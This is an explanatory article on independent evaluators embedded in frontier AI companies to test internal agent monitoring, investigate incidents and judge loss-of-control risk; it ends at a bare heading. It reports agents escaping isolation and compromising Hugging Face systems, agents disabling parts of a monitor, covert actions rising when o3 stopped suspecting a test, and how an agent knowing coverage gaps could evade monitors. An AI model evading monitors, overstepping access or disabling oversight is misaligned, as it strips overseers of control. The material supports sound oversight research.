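# Outside evaluators working inside frontier AI companies: testing monitoring, investigating incidents and judging loss-of-control risk

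## AI agents inside AI companies, their monitors, and outside evaluators

In embedded evaluation, staff of an independent organisation work temporarily inside a company that develops advanced AI, with access to its internal systems, records and employees. These companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators mostly examine how a company uses its own models internally and whether its employees would notice and stop a model that acted against their wishes. The practice is new; in 2026 the research nonprofit METR embedded staff at Anthropic and, together with a second nonprofit, Redwood Research, at OpenAI.

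### Agents and internal deployment

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An agent fixing a broken program, for example, will open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, perhaps for hours. The software around the model keeps a transcript of the instructions, the actions, their results and the model's written reasoning. Researchers call this reasoning, which the model writes before it acts or answers, the chain of thought. It is useful to anyone checking on an agent because a plan may show up there before the agent acts on it. But the chain of thought may be incomplete, or may not match the computation that produced the action.

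Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before the public can use them. It was extensive by 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, as of mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the humans' total working time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the ratio as days of "research output", which overstates it because an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful.

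How often the agents succeed depends heavily on the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures from November, which showed that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of complex coding jobs on the systems that serve models to users. People still set research priorities at OpenAI, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September publication needed at least one human intervention. Employees outside research use agents too. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the company's average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their AI output, measured in tokens (fragments of words), through its coding agent, Codex.

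The permissions agents need for this work probably matter more for safety than the amount of work they do. An agent that writes research code must be able to read and change that code. One that troubleshoots computing infrastructure needs some access to that infrastructure, and one that looks after training runs works close to the process that produces the next model. A customer who rents the same model gives it access to the customer's own files, but not to the AI company's code, infrastructure or training runs. Companies have mostly not disclosed exactly what their agents can access.

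For some years, outside evaluators tested models mainly in the weeks before public release, on the assumption that the danger began with release. In January 2025, METR published a post arguing against relying on pre-deployment testing, according to the summary in METR's *Updates*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." A developer may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, with wider permissions than any customer would grant. Training can be risky too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. For agents, those attempts involve running real commands on real computers.

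OpenAI has moved towards the same view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Two months later, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for each stage: containment in isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

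### Loss of control and rogue deployment

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their developers' intent and people cannot readily stop or correct them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists it alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

In misuse, a person supplies the harmful purpose and the model helps. If a thief gets a model to write code for breaking into a bank's network, the model has done what its user wanted. In an ordinary software failure, nobody supplies a harmful purpose and the program isn't pursuing one. For example, a clean-up script with the wrong folder name might delete a week of results, but once an engineer blocks the script, it won't search for another way to the folder.

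OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. The case fits the first half of the definition of loss of control better than the second, because OpenAI could still shut down the service it used for training and bring it back under tighter restrictions.

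The distinction affects which safeguards work. A developer can reduce misuse by screening customers and training models to refuse, and can limit the damage from bugs with testing and backups. These measures do little about a capable agent that is working towards something its developer did not want. To address that risk, the developer has to monitor the agent itself and allow for the possibility that it will interfere with the monitoring.

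A rogue deployment is a more specific event, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, if an agent with access to a company's computers started more copies of itself there, and no employee had asked for them or knew they existed, those copies would be a rogue deployment. On a plain reading, the term does not cover an agent that secretly sabotages its assigned task, because people know that agent is running. METR also considers how robust a rogue deployment would be, meaning how well it would withstand the company's security and monitoring. It judged that in early 2026, agents inside the four companies it studied could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

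### What a monitor does

A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reviews what agents do and flags anything suspicious. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment. Human readers could not keep up with the volume of agent activity. IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months.

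In outline, the monitor compares a transcript, finished or still in progress, with a description of the behaviour the company is worried about, then assigns a score or severity level. If the result is above some threshold, the monitor alerts a person, who reads the case and decides whether it was harmless, a mistake, or something that needs a response.

Setting the alert threshold is difficult at this scale. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand, ten million runs would give reviewers 10,000 false alarms to check. The company can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss some bad runs. OpenAI's monitor produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over the five months, many of them from red-teaming, in which company staff tested the system by acting as adversaries. Human reviewers can manage that rate of fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, but the rate is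 little evidence of how many runs deserved an alert.

A monitor can check an action before it happens and block it, or it can review the transcript afterwards. Blocking can prevent harm, but every check adds a delay and every false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Reviewing afterwards disrupts users less and works for catching problem behaviour that builds up over weeks, but it is much less useful against an action that causes damage within a minute. The system that IT Brief Australia described reviewed actions afterwards, with checks before each action as a possible later step.

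Developers can also stack several checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response. The first is activation probes, small detectors that work on the numbers inside the model as it runs instead of on the text it writes. After them come a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. With this arrangement, a company can run a check that needs little compute on nearly everything and save the checks that need more for cases that look odd.

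Monitoring coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor is set up to review. OpenAI said in November that it monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported. High coverage is necessary because a monitor cannot flag a run it never receives, but a monitor that receives every transcript can still misjudge important ones.

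### Why a developer's own assurance is weak evidence

A company can count the alerts its monitor raised, but it has no comparable count of what the monitor missed. In the five months of OpenAI's data, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare cases such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately works against its developer and hides it. This could mean that no scheming occurred or that the monitor could not recognise it.

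OpenAI also reported that its monitor had caught every interaction that employees separately flagged, along with others they had not. This is somewhat reassuring, but employees mostly notice conspicuous misbehaviour, so a monitor could catch everything they flag and still miss subtler cases. A harder test is to plant transcripts that contain harmful actions and see how many the monitor flags. The result depends on the quality of the planted transcripts, and if their writers work alongside the monitor's developers, both groups may well share the same ideas about what an attack looks like. Even when the monitor flags a planted transcript, a later filter can discard the case before any human sees it.

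A company also has an interest in concluding that its monitoring is adequate, because strict controls can disrupt its research. When OpenAI restricted its research environment after the July incident, the computing power going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rearranged their work. A developer that finds its monitoring inadequate may have to accept a similar disruption while competing with other companies. This can bias an assessment even if nobody lies, because people may stop looking for problems a little earlier than they otherwise would.

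An agent may also be able to interfere with its monitor. *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported in October that, by OpenAI's own account, the company's agents had disabled parts of the system meant to catch their misbehaviour. A lack of alerts is therefore harder to interpret, because the agents may have disabled the monitor. Earlier that month, METR had argued that companies should treat their tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

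Developers' statements still have value. OpenAI disclosed that episode itself, and a company's admission that its monitoring failed deserves much more weight than its claim that the monitoring works. Developers also know their own systems far better than outside evaluators do. Outside evaluators can add a check by people who did not build the system and do not need it to pass. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* makes this argument for independent testing in general, while warning that the science was then too young for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe. The institute wrote it under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, which it changed in February 2025.

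### Who the outside evaluators are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies.

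Redwood Research, based in Berkeley, California, works on ways to get useful work from a model safely even if the model is trying to subvert the people using it. Its researchers call this AI control. Philanthropic grants have paid for most of Redwood's work. Apollo Research started in London in 2023, also on philanthropic grants. It specialises in tests for scheming and other deceptive behaviour, and has developed such tests with OpenAI.

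The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, which funds it. It aims to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are, and it tests models for misuse and for autonomous behaviour that might limit human oversight. It is also one of METR's donors, so these organisations' funding is not entirely separate.

An embedded evaluator from an organisation like these may do three jobs. The first is to test monitoring by acting as a misbehaving agent and checking whether the monitoring flags it. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing it at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

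Outside evaluators also judge risk. A developer may write a risk report that describes the dangers its models pose and argues that they are acceptable. The evaluator then examines whether the evidence supports that conclusion, as METR did for two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Evaluators can do some of this work from outside the company, but claims about internal safeguards are hard to check without seeing the safeguards.

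The remaining job is to investigate incidents in which agents have acted against their developer's wishes. The evaluator works through the transcripts and other records to establish what the agents did and, if possible, why. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes two technical reports on the July incident, released together, one by OpenAI and the other by METR and Redwood Research.

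## How much access an outside evaluator can have

Testing a monitor, checking a risk report and investigating an incident all depend on information that companies don't publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluators "embedded" when their access is like an employee's. Most outside evaluators have had far less access. An evaluator with little access can still write a careful report, but readers may not notice how many of the company's statements the evaluator had to accept without checking them.

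### Querying a model from outside

With the least access, an evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads the answers, usually through an API. Researchers call this black-box access because the evaluator cannot see inside the model. It works well for showing that a model can do something. For example, if the model writes a working program to exploit a software flaw, the evaluator can confirm that ability without relying on the developer. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, it may have refused because of its safety training, or the evaluator may have prompted it badly.

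METR's earliest tests were of this kind. METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself onto new computers. It found early versions ineffective at this but did not get to test the version OpenAI released. The project became an independent nonprofit named METR that December.

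Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in 2024 that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight, though some people took these tests for audits. METR still describes its past work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as pilot risk assessments. An auditor normally has some right to the records it needs to form an opinion, but METR had only what each company chose to give it.

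A developer can make outside testing much more informative without showing anyone the model's internals. It can let the evaluator read the raw chain of thought, which public products often hide or summarise. The chain of thought may show that the model failed on purpose or guessed it was being tested. The developer can also supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so that the evaluator can distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. For its study of four companies in early 2026, METR got access to the companies' best internal models with raw chains of thought.

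The evaluator still learns only about the copy of the model that the company supplied. It has to trust the company about what permissions the model has internally, whether a monitor covers it and what staff do with the alerts. It may also have to trust that the company's own tests did not give a different answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation is useful because a company takes some risk in signing a false statement, but the evaluator still has to take the company's word for it.

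Timing is also a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

### Reading the company's risk case

In 2025, METR began to publish reviews of companies' safety arguments as well as tests of their models. That October, it released its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. A few days later it published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. For that review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, asked about the arguments in them, and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions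 as a result.

An evaluator who reads the full case can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether the company has overlooked an obvious danger. They can also compare the private and public versions and say whether the company cut anything that readers need. For example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating research. METR then updated its review and expected the public report to change along the same lines. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted version from 11 February and then a revised document received on 3 March.

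Document review can catch a weak argument but will probably miss a false premise, because the evidence behind the argument is harder to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report relied substantially on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. The report gave only summaries of the results, though METR had seen some of the underlying material through other collaborations. A reviewer with only the summaries could not tell whether the survey asked leading questions, or whether the company had run another test with a less favorable result.

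### Seeing inside the model

Before a model produces each piece of text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. An evaluator with white-box access can read and alter these numbers, and can train the model further with methods of its own choosing. With grey-box access, an intermediate level, the evaluator might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model (train it a little more) on custom data, but doesn't have access to the full internals.

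Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), published with the evaluation organisation AVERI, argues that evaluators now need white-box access to test for loss of control. Its main reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model that recognised a test could behave well only during it.

Apollo had some direct evidence of this from a project with OpenAI. Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions, meaning it secretly did something it was not supposed to do. When they removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

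This experiment shows that behaviour in tests can mislead, but on its own it doesn't establish a need for white-box access. The researchers edited text that the model had written, which takes more than ordinary black-box access but doesn't require reading activations. Apollo's better evidence for white-box access comes from Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its activations found unwritten signs of the same suspicion 6.5% of the time. An evaluator who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases. The tools may be wrong about some of them, since a pattern in the activations doesn't prove that the model suspected a test, and that is itself a reason for someone outside Anthropic to be able to check.

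Apollo asks companies and governments for three things. It wants the minimum standard of access to include raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with reduced safeguards, and activations. If a company can reduce a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use that control too. It also wants outside evaluators to generally get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from these changes, though that has little bearing on whether the measurements are right.

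Developers have reasons to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues explain that outsiders can use even the probabilities of next words to work out details of a model's design, and that deeper access could help them reconstruct parts of the model. People who evaluate several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Somebody inside the company also has to set up and supervise the access, often just before a release, when staff are busiest. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can handle most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a restricted interface, or by having them come on site.

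### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define this in detail. A January 2026 paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposes three levels of access to fill the gap. They matched each level to a standard that the Code mentions, though the matching is their own interpretation.

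| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Black-box, with raw chains of thought, helpful-only versions and the option to switch off safety filters | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and next-word probabilities | White-box, with activations and custom training methods |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | Adds details of the company's test methods and the model's settings | Adds full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data |
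| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

In practice, evaluators had much less access than this. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, which is less time than even the first level requires. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but can rarely design a new one or find out why an old one failed. Companies had provided the elements of the second level only separately, to different evaluators and sometimes years earlier. For the third level, the paper found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed commercial model.

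The paper also warns that one type of access does not make up for a lack of another. A full description of the training data won't reveal a hidden backdoor that shows up only in the activations, and access to activations is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't have enough time to analyze them.

These levels were designed for measuring a model's dangerous capabilities, so they are of limited help with the risks of internal deployment. An evaluator with everything in the right-hand column would know a great deal about the model but might never have spoken to the person who reads the monitor's alerts. Jacob Charnock, the lead author, later led the September paper on embedded assessments, which is largely about this gap.

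### Working on the premises with selected records

An evaluator who works in a developer's office can examine how a safeguard operates in practice. METR's tester at Anthropic, for example, could work on some of the company's live monitoring systems. An evaluator in the office who finds an unexplained gap in a log can also ask the engineer who maintains it in person, and may get an answer in five minutes that would take a week to get through formal questions.

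The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend on who chose the material. If a company provides 500 transcripts that its monitor flagged, the evaluator can check whether staff handled those cases sensibly, but can say almost nothing about the runs the monitor did not flag. Employees select the records they consider relevant, so if they have misunderstood the problem, their selection will reflect that misunderstanding even if nobody is hiding anything.

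METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but according to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could study the agents' behaviour in the records available to them, but they depended on OpenAI for some questions about what had happened on the machines.

### Holding an employee's access

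An evaluator with employee-level access can search for records as well as receive them. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into infrastructure (such as monitoring systems and training environments), personnel (through interviews, meetings and internal messaging) and documents (including agent logs and incident reports). Their standard is the access held by employees who do similar risk assessments or by senior alignment researchers. The company should also grant any other request for access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator.

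Evaluators who get only what the company's own risk team has may inherit that team's blind spots. The right to ask for more is important because it lets them examine things the team hadn't thought to check.

Evaluators with such access can check claims about the company as well as the model. They can compare the list of running agents with the list that the monitor covers, trace an alert to see whether a person read it, and ask employees whether a written policy matches what they do. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can observe models during training and follow decisions about how to build and deploy them. Earlier forms of outside testing offered almost no view of those decisions.

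Evaluators with the same access as employees may still not see the board's deliberations or legal advice. They cannot retrieve logs that the system never kept. They also cannot verify that the company will behave the same way after they leave, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously.

Access also helps only if there is a definite claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' claims about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is premature because companies don't usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. If so, an evaluator with full access could still have no agreed test to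 run. Cotra's objection seems right for the broad claim that a model is aligned. Narrower claims, such as that a monitor receives every run involving tools, are much easier to settle, and an employee's access makes the most difference for these.

### Anthropic's agreements with METR in autumn 2026

Anthropic widened METR's access in two steps. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic and METR agreed that METR would investigate incidents at Anthropic for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Eight weeks from that date was 4 November. METR's home page features its investigation of the OpenAI incident, but neither that page nor METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, includes an equivalent report on Anthropic. The work may have run over, or a report may be in review.

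Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader commitment, promising embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Gyges (2026), who quotes the commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, and nothing in a voluntary arrangement prevents that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later made a similar commitment on access.

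The second step came on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

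The terms were considerably more generous than those of the earlier exercises:

- Six METR staff received company hardware and workspace. Their access to internal tools and systems was nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.
- METR publishes the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, as Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported.
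- Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted.
- METR can disclose whether Anthropic used that power and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR attributes this right to *Our approach to risk assessment*, which it published on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement.

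Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report were done with different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let the company veto publication. They based their review solely on the internal version of the report and called it relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published about two weeks later, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the reviews cover different sections, it is impossible to tell how much of the second one's content is due to better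 access.

METR's better access did not give the public equally good evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which asks how much AI is speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders cannot weigh for themselves. They now have to trust METR's judgement rather than Anthropic's. That is probably an improvement, but other researchers cannot repeat the assessment as they could a test run through a public API. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

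### What counts as embedded

A tester might spend a month at a desk in the developer's office but see only records that the company has selected. The tester can question staff and will learn a good deal about how the company works, but for the records themselves, this is close to a document review. Calling the tester "embedded" would fairly describe where they sit, but it could lead readers to assume that somebody had checked for missing records.

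In the other case, a tester works from another city with the same logins as a senior employee and can search the logs, message anyone and join meetings. Charnock and colleagues focus on on-site work but accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with access like that of remote staff. They expect evaluators in the office to get more context and quicker conversations than remote ones, and the company to have stronger control over sensitive systems. A company may also refuse to open its most sensitive systems to someone outside the building, and the remote tester would then not have full access.

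The remote tester is better described as embedded than the one in the office, because only the remote tester could find and open an important record that nobody at the company had pointed out. That ability is a practical test for such cases. By that test, the METR team that arrived at Anthropic in October is much closer to being embedded than the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI, even though both worked on site.

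## Testing a company's monitoring from the inside

Before Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, METR had done narrower work inside two companies, playing a misbehaving agent to test whether each company's monitoring would detect the misbehavior.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In early 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. According to METR, Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and offered feedback throughout.

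Rein wrote a 26-page report, which METR shared with Anthropic and, in redacted form, with some of its own staff. METR published a short post on 26 March. In May, it added more detailed findings to the post from its Frontier Risk Report, which had used the exercise as evidence about Anthropic.

The exercise revealed several new vulnerabilities. METR thought none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR said in March that some had been fixed, but did not say how many remained. Anthropic's staff fixed at least one within a day of its discovery.

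The exercise also gave Anthropic test material, including transcripts in which agents carry out covert attacks. These may be more useful than the list of faults. A finding has little further use once the company fixes the fault, but the company can test every new version of its monitor on the same transcripts to see whether the monitor has improved.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

The second exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research. By coincidence, the Hugging Face incident became public on the first day. METR treats its investigation of that incident as separate work.

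The two testers had access to OpenAI's internal codebase, the monitor's prompts and configuration, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers from the monitoring, safety and security teams. Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the testers mainly wanted to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The testers worked under stricter conditions than employees. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

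The evaluators' 61-page internal report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The leadership teams at METR and Redwood received a 38-page version redacted by OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The public account came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. It was brief by prior agreement, and OpenAI had the final say on what was too sensitive to include.

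The testers found several new vulnerabilities and estimated that the monitor's coverage was incomplete. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) noted. The claim also does not cover faults that OpenAI regards as outside those safeguards. To check it, independent testers would have to go back into the company and repeat the tests.

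### Coverage, catch rate and response

To test whether a company's monitoring works, an evaluator has to ask separately how much activity the monitor covers, how often it catches problems in that activity, whether anyone acts on the alerts, and how long the response takes.

Apollo Research has proposed a similar breakdown for future embedded evaluations. A November post, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), lists six claims for evaluators to test. The first is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally, and the second is that they would detect a rogue deployment. Another is that the company can trust the monitors, which isn't obvious when it has built them from its own internal models.

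The OpenAI testers could give only a range for coverage, though measuring it should in principle only require counting. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic they could measure, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, was eligible for monitoring. For OpenAI's internal Codex agents, the figure was 99.2%. These estimates leave out some internal agents because METR couldn't tell how much traffic those agents produced.

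"Eligible" traffic is traffic that OpenAI intended to reach a monitor, but errors, overload or bugs may have stopped some of it from arriving. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that one fault probably left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem before the exercise and fixed it during it. If the estimate is right, the monitor reviewed roughly 89% of Codex traffic in that period, rather than 99%. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a better one.

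In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. The figures describe different months, so both may be correct. But anyone who had read only the March figure would have been far too confident about coverage in the summer, which is a good reason to have an outsider check how much traffic a monitor receives.

The catch rate is the share of harmful acts the monitor flags among those it reviews. It is harder to measure than coverage, because testers have to rely on planted examples.

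A monitor with a high catch rate still misses activity it doesn't cover. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If this is right, OpenAI already had a tool that could recognise the problem but failed to apply it to the internal test where the problem arose. However, OpenAI reached this conclusion after the incident, when it knew what the guardrails needed to find.

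Staff may investigate an alert and still let the activity continue. On 27 June, weeks before the incident became public, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in an internal evaluation. The on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This case would have been a success in a test that counted only alerts.

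How quickly someone intervenes also matters. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Clearer rules about who may stop a run, and when, might have ended it a couple of hours sooner, whereas a faster monitor would have saved at most 15 minutes.

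Red-teaming exercises are better suited to testing a monitor than the people who respond to its alerts. At Anthropic, staff advised the tester as he worked, so at least some of them knew about the test. Testing how an on-call engineer would handle a real alert at three in the morning would require something more like an unannounced fire drill.

### Whether a monitor would catch something eventually

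People who defend imperfect monitoring often say that it doesn't need to catch everything, because a misaligned agent would misbehave more than once and the monitor would eventually catch something. Simple arithmetic shows when this argument holds. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any company.

Suppose a monitor covers 85% of agent activity and catches half of the harmful acts it reviews. The chance that it detects a given harmful act is 0.85 × 0.5, or 42.5%. The 57.5% chance that it misses the act is made up of a 15% chance that it never receives the act and a 42.5% chance that it reviews the act but doesn't flag it.

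If an agent commits ten harmful acts, and the monitor's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.575^10, or about 0.4%. Under these assumptions, even a mediocre monitor would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor's failures are independent, which may well be false. The ten acts could come from one agent doing similar things in the same part of the company's systems. If one shared gap hides them all whenever it hides the first, the chance that all ten go unnoticed stays at 57.5%, the same as for a single act. A monitor with the same average performance could therefore miss all ten acts 0.4% of the time or 57.5% of the time, depending on whether its failures are related.

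Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose all ten acts happen in the same place, which the monitor either covers or doesn't, but the monitor judges each act it receives independently. It would miss all ten about 15% of the time. Almost all of that is the chance that the agent is working somewhere the monitor doesn't cover, which more acts in the same place won't reduce.

All of these figures also depend on the assumption that the agent chooses where to act at random. An agent that was trying to avoid detection and knew which activity the monitor didn't cover would act there, and the 85% coverage would offer no protection. Coverage measured as a share of traffic can therefore be very misleading when an agent is deliberately evading the monitor.

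A company that relies on catching a misbehaving agent eventually has to be able to tolerate what the agent does before it is caught. In the independent case, an agent would on average complete one or two acts undetected before the monitor caught one. That might be fine if each act is minor and reversible, but it is much worse if the first act causes serious damage or makes later acts harder to detect. The argument is also less reassuring for an agent that behaves well for months and then does one harmful thing, because the monitor has only one chance to catch it.

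Rein's overall judgement of Anthropic's monitoring was similar. He expected it to catch at least some attacks from a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it was much less likely to catch any given attack. METR quotes his warning that some of the uncaught attacks could prepare the way for larger ones. He also thought a later investigation would probably uncover most attacks, as long as the agent had not tampered with the monitoring first. One detection can therefore be very useful if it prompts staff to review everything else the agent did and the agent has left the records intact.

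### What three weeks cannot show

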